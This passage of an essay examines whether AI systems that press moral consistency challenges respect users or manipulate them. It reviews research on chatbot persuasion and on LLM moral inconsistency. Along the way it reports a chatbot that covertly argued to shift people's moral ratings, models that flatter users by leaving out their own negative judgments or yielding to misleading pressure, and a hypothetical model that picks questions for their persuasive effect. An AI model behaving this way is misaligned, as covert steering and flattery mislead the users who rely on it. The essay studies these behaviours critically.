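If these figures refer to the same measure, bias rose from 36 percent of its 2007 level to about 40 percent, so most of the improvement survived. Even so, Kumar and colleagues had expected the decline to continue as long as institutions kept improving. The rise is easier to explain if people had merely followed their neighbours than if they had reasoned their way to acceptance, because it is hard to see why they would lose their reasons in four years. The cause is still in dispute. Cox and colleagues reject two popular explanations for young men's declining support for gay rights, that they are more religious and that they are more conservative.

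Rehren and Blunden also suggest that reasoning might count as an important cause of the decline in homophobia if it was the main cause of a tenth of that decline, but perhaps not if the share was half a percent. Kumar and Campbell give no figure. In *Response to Louise Antony* (2023), they write that their model covers only one mechanism of progress and that they do not claim it is more powerful than others. This makes their position easier to defend but much less informative. But Rehren and Blunden note that Kumar and Campbell's book calls its kind of progress "more reliable and durable" than any other and advises activists on how to achieve more of it.

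### Inferring causes from history

Rehren and Blunden mainly object that the historical record cannot support a claim about direct causes. Kumar and Campbell would have to show that better factual beliefs led people to change their moral views, and then that this happened through consistency reasoning.

Most of the book's evidence is about people's access to facts rather than what they believed. For example, the internet has given people vastly more access to science over the past three decades, but average scientific knowledge has barely improved.

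Even if factual and moral beliefs both improved across a society, they may not have improved in the same people. Suppose that all 100 people in a town oppose same-sex marriage. Over ten years, 40 of them learn that somebody they love is gay, and 40 drop their opposition. On a graph, both numbers rise together. But if only 16 people did both, then 40 percent of those who learned about a loved one changed their minds (16 of 40), and so did 40 percent of everyone else (24 of 60), so learning about a loved one made no difference. If 35 people had done both, the figures would have been 88 and 8 percent, and the graph would have looked the same.

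In the Pew surveys, support rose within generations, so younger generations replacing older ones can't explain the whole increase. The surveys show that many people changed their minds, but not which people or why.

The order of events is uncertain too. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, found that the share of Americans who reported having a gay or lesbian friend rose sharply in the 1990s, and that having one may have strongly influenced support for gay rights. But tolerant people are also more likely to make gay friends, and a gay man will probably come out first to the relatives he expects to take it well. Similarly, a politician who argues publicly for a cause may be joining a change that is already under way.

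A third factor could also have caused both changes. People who are open to new experiences tend to seek out information, and their moral views also differ from other people's. Rising prosperity might make people less worried about themselves, and so more curious about other groups and more generous towards them. Pressure to conform can change both what people believe about a group and how they think it should be treated. Rehren and Blunden claim only that nobody has ruled these factors out, not that any of them was responsible.

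Suppose, though, that learning about his daughter did change the father's view of gay people in general. He may have compared her with strangers and found no relevant difference, but he may instead have become less anxious around gay people or more sympathetic to them. Rehren and Blunden cite a review which found that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, while knowledge of the other group seems to matter less. He could also have applied a general principle, such as that adults may love whom they choose.

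Kumar and colleagues agree that empathy comes first. The dispute is about what extends the father's empathy from his daughter to strangers. As with Marius's mother, if the father sincerely believes there is a relevant difference between the two, that belief should block consistency reasoning but not the spread of sympathy. If reasoning is the cause, people who care a lot about consistency should also change most, as they did in the Spanish study of collective blame.

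To test this, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, starting before they learned that a friend or relative was gay. They would need to record what people knew, how they felt, whether they had compared their friend or relative with strangers, and what they thought about gay rights, along with their education, religion and income. Rehren and Blunden know of no historical case with data like these, and consider the argument from history "dead" for now. They think researchers could make more progress by studying how often people reason about consistency in everyday life, and whether the effects last. If they do, many small changes could add up to a large one.

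Few explanations of any large social change would meet this demanding standard. Rehren and Blunden reply that anyone who advises activists based on a causal theory needs good evidence for that theory. They conclude only that the evidence should not change anyone's mind either way about Kumar and Campbell's explanation. That seems right about the size of the effect, but too strict about whether there was any effect. Experiments have shown that people sometimes revise their judgments when they compare cases, and it would be surprising if no parents of gay children had done so.

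Kumar and Campbell do not appear to have published a direct reply to Rehren and Blunden, although a chapter by Kumar and May on moral reasoning and progress cites them. In their response to Antony, published the year before the critique, Kumar and Campbell accepted that people do not gain moral knowledge through reasoning alone and must also learn about one another by living and working together.

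### Argument and social practice

The philosopher Agnes Tam goes further in her 2020 article "Why Moral Reasoning Is Insufficient for Moral Progress". In passages that Rehren and Blunden quote, she accepts that arguments help to reveal inconsistencies, but she thinks British abolitionists succeeded because they gave their compatriots "We-reasons" to redefine "the social norm of British honor". Such reasons appeal to people as members of a group, unlike Marius's question to his mother about what she would want for her own son. An abolitionist using a We-reason would ask whether a nation that prided itself on its honour could go on trading in human beings.

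An appeal like this gives people a motive that a bare inconsistency may not, because they care what their group stands for and whether its other members think well of them. It can also be dangerous, since national honour has inspired plenty of cruelty. Tam's explanation of abolition is a causal claim about history, so Rehren and Blunden's doubts about timing and other causes also apply to it.

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, emphasises social movements and what she calls experiments in living. In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, she argues that people learn what kinds of society are possible by trying them. Some moral disagreements depend on predictions that comparing cases cannot settle. If a planter says the colonies will collapse without slavery, the best way to find out is to free the slaves somewhere. Similarly, anyone who feared that same-sex marriage would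 damage other people's families could look at the Netherlands, which has allowed it since 2001.

Anderson's view is compatible with Kumar and Campbell's, because experiments in living can supply the accurate beliefs that their model requires. Kumar and Campbell also draw on her earlier book, *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), for the idea that groups need to live and work together and share positions of power.

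May doubts that integration is the most important condition. Black and white people interact more in Alabama than in California, he says, but racism is no less common in Alabama. He thinks people must trust and respect each other before they will take each other's arguments seriously. His example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who belonged to the Westboro Baptist Church, which is notorious for denouncing homosexuality and picketing soldiers' funerals. She gave up its views after people on Twitter answered her provocative posts with kindness and patient argument. She had not lived or worked with these people, though she later befriended some. May admits that she might be an exception, and we can't tell from her story how much of the change was due to the arguments and how much to the kindness.

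## What happens when an AI system asks the questions?

Few people are as patient as the strangers who talked with Megan Phelps-Roper on Twitter. A language model, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can keep up that kind of conversation with anyone with a phone. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, two philosophers proposed a system that would question people about their moral opinions.

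### The Socratic assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) want to use technology to make people morally better. They consider biotechnology, which other philosophers had suggested, dangerous. Others had suggested AI systems that make or recommend moral decisions, but Lara and Deckers prefer an AI assistant that talks with its users. It would supply relevant facts, ask users what they mean by their words, and check whether their conclusions follow from their premises, while letting them reach their own verdicts.

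In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI will do more than human teaching to improve people's morals only if it makes them better at deciding for themselves. He thinks the main rival proposals fail because they disregard personal autonomy.

In the Nautilus interview *Can AI help us be better people*, the philosopher Jon Rueda describes a rival kind of system that starts from its user's values and recommends a course of action. If the pork buyer told such an adviser that they cared about animal suffering, it might suggest lentils. A Socratic assistant would ask how dogs differ from pigs and let the buyer decide what to buy. Both systems could draw on the same inconsistency, but the adviser would resolve it for the buyer. Rueda objects that people who rely on such advice get no better at making decisions.

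At the time of the interview, nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara about it. Researchers have built related systems. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) mentions ProberBot, which questions people while they make investment decisions, and Reflecti-Mate, which asks people about personal decisions without telling them what to do. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that prompts believers in conspiracy theories to reflect on how uncertain the grounds for their beliefs are.

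In *The Maieutic Machine*, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi says she would like AI systems to respond to ethical questions with questions of their own. One of her examples is whether the user would reach the same conclusion if they were the person most exposed to the risks, which is close to what Marius asked his mother.

An AI system can influence people without recommending anything, because it chooses the questions. Socrates mostly asked questions too, but he chose every premise that led Polus to the conclusion. Suppose a chatbot asks about eating dogs whenever somebody mentions bacon, but never asks a vegetarian about the mice that die in crop harvests. It pushes its users in one direction, even if each question sounds open.

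People may also defer to the system instead of thinking. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) argues that people who find an AI system's reasons convincing can grow morally, while people who simply trust the system may not, and may even understand less than before. The paper is about advice, but people can also defer to what they think a question implies. If a chatbot asks how pigs differ from dogs, some users will take this as a hint that there is no important difference.

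One possible remedy is a system that openly disagrees, since people may find it easier to resist an opponent than a teacher. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) tested AI teammates with different personas in group discussions. Groups with a contrarian teammate drew on a slightly broader range of moral considerations and, in particular, appealed somewhat more to care for others. About 71 percent of all messages contained no moral words.

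### Experiments with AI questioning

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI system shows people two of their own moral judgments, asks how they fit together, and records which one they revise. Researchers could run one with the paired cases from *Fallible but improvable*, having a chatbot bring the two cases together instead of showing them on the same screen. Existing studies test other kinds of questioning.

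*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper, describes two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. In the first, a chatbot asked people questions that prompted them to spell out the arguments for their position on gun regulation based on mental health. Other participants wrote reflections without these questions, or used an AI system that either helped them manage their emotions or corrected their grammar. Among people with extreme positions, those who answered the chatbot's questions moderated their views more than those in the other groups. The grammar group is a useful comparison because its members also typed their opinions into an AI system.

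The second experiment compared AI questions with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the conversations affected some behavior as well as stated views.

The effect was largest for abortion, even though a semester of philosophy barely changed the Princeton students' views on it. But the parties already agreed more about abortion than about the other issues, so people may have had an obvious compromise to move towards. Most of the change came from people who were initially unsure of their views, took their cues from political leaders, or seldom talked with supporters of the other party, so the questions probably changed firm convictions much less.

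The conversations suggest that considering other perspectives led people to moderate their views, since the quality of their arguments did not improve. This differs from moral consistency reasoning, because someone can become more moderate about abortion out of sympathy for the other side and still judge two similar pregnancies differently. The chatbot asked people for reasons but did not point out conflicts between their judgments.

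A month later, some of the effects had lasted and others had not. The effects hardly spread to issues people had not discussed. Someone who has resolved an inconsistency should also judge closely related cases differently, but voter identification and abortion are too loosely related for this result to be much evidence about consistency.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes closer to reflective equilibrium, but with only nine participants. They spent about 18 minutes discussing their choices in the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, and then judged 50 cases. A model based on each person's dialogue predicted these judgments with 65 percent accuracy, compared with 53 percent for a simpler system. The researchers wanted to teach AI systems what individuals value, so the result shows that structured reflection helps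 a machine predict people's judgments, but not that it makes people more consistent.

AI questioning may also affect how firmly people hold their beliefs. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, ran a randomised experiment with 400 people. They concluded that a structured conversation with personalised Socratic questions can make people more ready to recognise that their beliefs may be wrong. On Benson's reading, recognising this is the proper response to a Socratic refutation. But it need not resolve any inconsistency, since someone who buys pork could become less sure of both verdicts and keep buying it.

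Even help with reasoning can change what people care about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports an experiment in which a language model helped participants think about other people's dilemmas and write advice. Although the participants wrote the advice themselves, their value priorities shifted temporarily towards more personal concerns.

### When the AI has a conclusion in mind

Many more experiments have tested AI systems that argue for a conclusion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were. The acts included a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler and a manager promoting an incompetent relative.

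After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In half of these conversations, the chatbot secretly tried to change the rating, arguing for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5. In the other half, a second chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again immediately afterwards and about two weeks later.

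| | People | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot discussed a neutral topic | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes had not faded after two weeks. They grew slightly, but by an amount small enough to be chance. However, the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move their ratings in the same direction. The neutral conversations would not reveal this effect, because their average combines high and low first ratings. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. A larger experiment that randomised the direction of the argument for every act would be more convincing.

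Both chatbots ended every message with an open question. In the persuasive conversations, the system used these questions to promote a conclusion it had already chosen, so asking questions does not by itself make a chatbot Socratic in Lara and Deckers' sense.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. That is possible, but a person could also notice that a chatbot was arguing with them and still find it no more convincing than one that chatted about cats. Similarly, participants in *Beyond argumentation* felt as much in control of their decisions after the AI questions as in the other conditions, but feeling in control is weak evidence of how strongly something has influenced a person.

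### Reasons, deference and facts

People sometimes follow moral advice that comes without reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The researchers varied whether the advice included an argument and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The advice influenced participants' judgments even without an argument. Landes and colleagues also found that language models persuaded people as much as human advisers did in everyday dilemmas, although people rated the humans as more trustworthy.

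Deference is probably not the whole explanation. Some participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) discussed moral choices with an AI system and were interviewed afterwards. They said the discussion had led them to try to take a more rational view, but they did not treat the system as the final authority and thought it lacked the empathy that moral judgment needs.

Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, had 101 people talk briefly with ChatGPT-4o about eating meat, a topic close to the pork buyer's. Afterwards, participants were less committed to eating meat and less inclined to think it natural or necessary, but they found it just as normal and nice as before. The study compared people only with their own earlier answers, so some may have changed their ratings because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

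The evidence for lasting change is strongest for factual beliefs. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, with no significant rebound after two months. In a later experiment with 955 people, reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, researchers described the AI system to some participants as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the conversations reduced belief either way. This suggests that the arguments accounted for much of the effect, whoever people thought was making them.

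Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Conversations with a model that debunked the theory substantially reduced belief in it, compared with two control conditions. That fits Kumar and Campbell's view that false beliefs about a group help sustain prejudice. But these models supplied facts and evidence, which a question about dogs and pigs does not. A chatbot that only asked questions might therefore persuade people less, although the activity that reduced collective blame of Muslims worked mainly through questions.

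Unlike a general argument, a consistency challenge also requires knowledge of what the particular person believes. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about its opponents. A chatbot that stores a user's past conversations may hold a good deal of information about their moral opinions, including some they have forgotten expressing.

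### How consistent are the models?

People notice other people's inconsistencies more readily than their own, so a model with inconsistent judgments might still help a person notice theirs. But if it can't reliably recognise which differences between cases matter morally, it may accuse people of inconsistencies they do not have, or accept bad excuses for real ones.

Several models have shown the same inconsistency as the pork buyer. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked four older models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models went along with the phrase 59 percent of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95 percent of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. They also rationalised violence in 19 percent of the texts about farmed animals and under 1 percent of the others.

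In another part of the study, seven models showed no preference when they had to choose between saving a human and a chimpanzee with equal cognitive capacities. A person who gave these answers would seem to believe that species alone does not matter, and would then have to explain why dogs deserve more protection than pigs. But the refusals may come from a safety rule against disturbing text about pets, which would make them poor evidence of a moral judgment. According to Nautilus' *AI's innate bias against animals*, later language models still readily give recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs.

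Models are more consistent when only the wording of a case changes. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five leading models ten scenarios in two wordings each. Every model reached the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten. Madur also presented ten scenarios in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race, religion or occupation. DeepSeek's model changed its verdict in three of the ten, but in only one when it reasoned before answering. The second comparison is closer to a test of whether models judge like cases alike, though a detail such as occupation could sometimes be morally relevant.

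The models also disagreed with each other about 21 of Madur's 100 scenarios. On these, they agreed little more than they would by chance. Users who discuss such a case with different chatbots could therefore get opposite opinions, stated with similar fluency.

Yes-or-no questions produce much less stable answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty dilemmas to ten leading models in more than 1.3 million trials. A model that answers yes when asked whether it approves of an action should answer no when asked whether it opposes the action, but many did not. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, the word "no" and the position of the options shifted the answers of one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.91.

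But when the same models rated how acceptable each action was, their ratings were fairly stable across scales and wordings, and their free-text decisions mostly matched them. The models seem to have reasonably settled positions on these dilemmas that yes-or-no questions often fail to reveal. This is mildly encouraging for a Socratic chatbot, since it will mostly respond in free text.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports a higher rate of contradiction. The researchers told three models to reason within a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, about several versions of the same scenario, then translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions. The rates ranged from almost none to 78 percent, depending on the theory and the scenario. However, all three models were small, and some versions raised slightly different moral issues,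 so a few of the contradictions may have been reasonable distinctions.

Changing who tells the story affects a language model's moral verdict more than changing the wording does. Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four older models on everyday disputes. In 38 percent of the disputes, the verdict stayed the same after superficial rewording but flipped when the point of view changed. If both parties to a quarrel described it to such a model, each could get the answer that the other is to blame.

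### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model would be bad at Socratic questioning, because it would agree with Polus that tyrants are happy instead of showing him that this conflicts with his other beliefs.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared language models' independent evaluations of forum posts with the replies they wrote to users. In the posts, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models that had judged a user to be in the wrong often left this out of their reply. They had evidently identified the problem, so better moral judgment alone would not have made them raise it.

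Training a model to argue consistently does not seem to cure sycophancy either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to make more decisive moral arguments. It still sided with whichever party to the conflict was narrating in 44 percent of the test cases, compared with 45 percent before the training. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples reduced its siding with the narrator to 27 percent, but increased its acceptance of the user's framing from 5 to 29 percent of posts.

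A good questioner should also recognise when the other person makes a good point. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how models respond to valid corrections and to misleading pressure. The models could tell the two apart on factual questions but not on moral ones. If the pork buyer claimed that dogs deserve more protection because people bred them as companions, such a model might concede without asking about wolves or pet pigs. It might concede just as easily if the buyer gave an irrelevant reason, such as that dogs bark.

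Developers cannot reliably fix this by telling a model not to be sycophantic. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which covers six models, that instruction made a Llama model agree with users even more. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected, disagreeing with users more than they had without the instruction. A person talking to an overcorrected model might mistake its reflexive disagreement for a sign that their views are inconsistent.

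### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to "seek the truth together" with users. Models were to help people make their own best decisions and to avoid "steering users with an agenda". A consistency challenge could fit that description, provided the model would accept any coherent answer equally.

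*Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI does not want its models to choose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society. OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and it says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, meaning that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it.

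On this approach, a model should seriously challenge a user who asks it to test their moral views, but it should probably just give the recipe to a user who wants one for pork chops. The right response is less clear when someone asks whether eating pork is wrong. The model could set out the main arguments or ask about eating dogs, and either could fit what the user wants. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need to use judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, and deciding whether to ask about dogs takes that kind of judgment.

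In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and be wary of promoting its own views. One reason is that Claude talks to many people, so nudging them all towards the same opinion could affect society far more than if one person did so.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest when people would rather not hear it, and should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. This can conflict with caution about influencing many people at once. A model that keeps quiet about an obvious inconsistency may be withholding something the user would want to know, but pointing it out to everyone who mentions eating meat could change what a great many people eat.

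## Does pressing a consistency challenge respect a person's agency or steer them?

A friend who asks the pork buyer how pigs differ from dogs may be treating the buyer as someone who can think the matter through. The friend may also have already decided what the buyer should conclude, and be using questions to get there. This is steering only if it also moves the buyer in a way that bypasses or narrows their own judgment. There are good arguments on both sides about whether consistency challenges do that.

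### The case for respect

A consistency challenge uses only what the person already believes. The friend does not ask the buyer to accept a theory of animal rights, and the challenge fails if the buyer sincerely sees a relevant difference. This gives the buyer more control over the result than most other ways of arguing about morality would.

The friend also offers a reason and leaves the buyer to weigh it. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, defines moral persuasion as offering reasons to change someone's mind about a moral matter, and argues that this recognises the other person as able to respond to reasons. Someone who explains what plastic does to the environment wants the listener to understand why they should recycle, while someone who says "recycle, or else" wants only a change in behaviour.

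Saying nothing can be condescending. In Galley's main example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has good evidence to present at the lecture, but he doesn't share it with her because he thinks it would be hopeless. Galley calls this paternalistic because David distrusts Rebecca's capacity to engage with his reasons and substitutes his own opinion of her competence for hers. He treats her as something to manage. Galley thinks he should instead assume that she has made a particular mistake, such as relying on bad sources, which the right evidence could correct.

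That assumption fits the pork buyer well. People notice other people's inconsistencies more readily than their own, so the buyer may never have compared the two verdicts. A friend who sees the conflict but assumes the buyer would never understand is making the same mistake as David.

Galley's argument applies only to silence that comes from distrust. David would have done nothing wrong if he had been tired or in a hurry. An AI system might supply a pork recipe without comment because the user asked only for a recipe, or because its developer worries about influencing millions of people at once. Neither implies that this user cannot reason. The argument therefore gives the friend a stronger reason to speak up than it gives the system.

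### The case for steering

The person asking the questions controls much of the argument. The friend can choose whether to compare the buyer's pork with Fred's basement or with a well-run dairy farm. If the friend asks about dogs first, the buyer commits to the judgment they are surer of before considering pork, as participants in the collective blame activity did with white attackers. If the friend then says the buyer must either accept that pork is wrong too or name a difference, the buyer may not think of accepting dog meat or leaving the question open.

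The friend also decides when the conversation is over. If the buyer mentions companionship, the friend asks about wolves, but if the buyer says "I suppose pork is wrong", the friend asks nothing more. The case against pork therefore succeeds the first time the buyer can't answer a question, however many the buyer has already answered.

Suppose each new question has a one in five chance of making the buyer give in, through fatigue or a momentary loss for words, regardless of the merits. After five questions, the chance that the buyer has given in is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. After ten, it is 89 percent. If the friend kept asking questions after a concession, and the buyer was just as likely to switch back each time, the buyer would be about equally likely to be on either side after ten questions. Stopping at the first concession therefore favors the friend, even when the buyer is wavering at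 random.

A defender of the friend could reply that some case has to come first, and that every order favours something. People defend "nudges", subtle influences designed to get people to choose better, in much the same way. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers with the example of Jones, who cannot avoid bumping into other passengers on a packed subway train, but is not therefore entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door. Similarly, a questioner has to use some order, but could still do wrong by choosing one because it gets the desired answer.

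### Hidden influence

Many philosophers distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider an influence covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The cases they discuss in *Online Manipulation* (2019) include advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers.

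Marius did not manipulate his mother by this definition. She could see that he wanted to save Baalsrud and how his question about Oslo was meant to change her mind. A friend's question about dogs is usually just as open. It would be manipulative if the friend pretended to be curious while following a script that a campaign group had tested for its effect on shoppers.

An AI system can hide much more. Users normally can't read its developer's instructions or find out that it brings up dogs before pigs with everyone. In the Hong Kong experiment, participants may not have noticed that a chatbot was trying to change their minds. Users could ask a system what it is trying to do, but this helps only if the answer is accurate.

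The definition also requires the influencer to exploit a weakness. Wanting consistent views hardly counts as a weakness, because people who did not care about contradictions could not learn from them. Fear of looking like a hypocrite is a better candidate, because it can make a person concede just because they cannot think of a reply in time, even if a good reply exists. A questioner who relies on that fear, as Socrates sometimes seems to have relied on shame, comes much closer to manipulation.

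Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be done openly. He borrows the example of Mike, who does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York. Mike spends the weekend openly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman's appeal to a car buyer's pride would not be manipulative if the buyer saw through it. He thinks this is mistaken, because whether the salesman acted manipulatively should depend on what the salesman did.

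This objection matters because it means that a consistency challenge can be open without being respectful. For example, a friend could tell the buyer about a plan to make them feel guilty about bacon, then carry it out at every meal.

### Faulty mental states

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if a person dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account of manipulation but argues against it. Noggle has since developed his theory, which he now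 calls the Mistake Account, in a 2025 book and in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

On the 1996 view, whether the friend manipulates the buyer depends on what response the friend is trying to produce. Horror may be a fitting response to a factory farm, and a friend who thinks so does not manipulate the buyer by evoking it. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about the Golden Rule. Asking people to imagine being on the receiving end, as Marius did, appeals largely to their feelings, but it is hard to believe that everyone who does so is manipulating them.

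But a friend who tells the buyer there are two options, knowing there are four, is trying to give the buyer a false belief. The friend could also misdirect the buyer's attention, for instance by describing Fred's knives at such length that the buyer never asks how farmers treat pigs.

Noggle judged these faults by the influencer's own standards, while some other philosophers judge them by the facts. The difference matters when a questioner is sincere but mistaken. If Vlastos was right that the argument about shame depends on an ambiguity, Socrates gave Polus a bad reason to accept his conclusion. On Noggle's view, Socrates manipulated Polus only if he had noticed the ambiguity, but on the other view he may have manipulated Polus without noticing it.

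The objective standard is easier to apply to an AI system, because nobody has to work out what the system believes. Testers can check what false beliefs users form, including any they infer just from the system asking a question. On Noggle's 1996 view, these false beliefs would be an accident if neither the system nor its developers intended them. Developers who saw the pattern in their tests and decided to keep it could no longer call it an accident.

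The theory doesn't easily account for nagging and peer pressure, which can work without giving anyone a false belief. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as another form of manipulation. The encyclopedia quotes an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced but takes the drug to keep the relationship pleasant. The pork buyer might likewise agree with the friend to keep dinner peaceful. A chatbot usually has less of this power, since most users lose little by disappointing it and can close the window.

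### Careless influence and missing reasons

Klenk thinks all manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, people act manipulatively if and only if they aim to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have to do, think or feel it. A manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

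Two friends could ask the same question about dogs in the same words and differ on this test. One asks because the comparison gives the buyer a reason to reconsider, and would drop the question if the comparison gave none. The other asks because the question puts people off pork, and would have told disgusting stories about bacon instead if those had worked better.

Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most of them could not understand causes. Language models can now set out the reasons for and against eating pork in detail, so understanding is no longer the main obstacle. Training is more likely to be the problem. If a developer rewarded a system for changing people's ratings, or for keeping them talking, it might ask about dogs only because that question scored well. It could then explain the reasons perfectly even though they played no part in its choice of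 question. Testers could give such a system pairs of cases that differ in an obviously relevant way. If it pressed users just as hard about those, it would probably be careless in Klenk's sense.

Klenk accepts that his definition makes manipulators of many salespeople, and of parents who get young children to do things without explaining why. He replies that manipulation is not always wrong. The definition also has a gap when applied to consistency challenges, because it covers only the reasons for what the influencer wants. A friend who sincerely wants the buyer to understand the arguments against pork, but hides every argument in its favor, is not careless by Klenk's definition.

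Breakey (2023) addresses this kind of selective honesty in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*. In one example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that she thinks would wrongly make him doubt her position, so she leaves them out. Everything she says is true, and she believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation if Bob has no compelling reason to expect it. Bob presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and he has not agreed to let Anna select it for him. Her strategy also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it works only while Bob does not know about it.

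A friend who avoids mentioning companionship, fearing that the buyer will use it as an excuse, treats the buyer as Anna treats Bob. The conclusion also may not last, because, as Breakey points out, beliefs reached this way are vulnerable when the missing evidence turns up. The buyer might give up pork on Monday, hear about companionship from a dog breeder on Friday, and go back to pork with less trust in the friend.

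People don't have to mention everything. Breakey excuses those who have little time and focus on what they consider most important, though this excuse weakens as a conversation gets longer. He also excuses salespeople, lawyers and others when everyone expects them to argue for one side. A friend's animal-rights T-shirt gives the buyer some warning that the friend may do this, but a general-purpose AI assistant gives no such warning. Lack of time is also a weak excuse for the assistant, because it could name the missing options in a sentence.

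### Can good reasons be paternalistic?

Even a questioner who hides nothing may be disrespectful. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on their deliberation. In his example, which Galley quotes, Claire has just got into several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes, and her father, Peter, worries that she will choose badly. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, job-placement data and other evidence to get her to choose law, though she has another month to decide. The evidence may be excellent, but Claire has lost the chance to work out for herself what to look for, and the decision is less fully her own.

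The friend's question can intrude in a similar way, because thinking of a good comparison is part of moral reasoning and the friend has done that part for the buyer. But Claire was about to think about her choice anyway, while the buyer might never have thought of the comparison without help.

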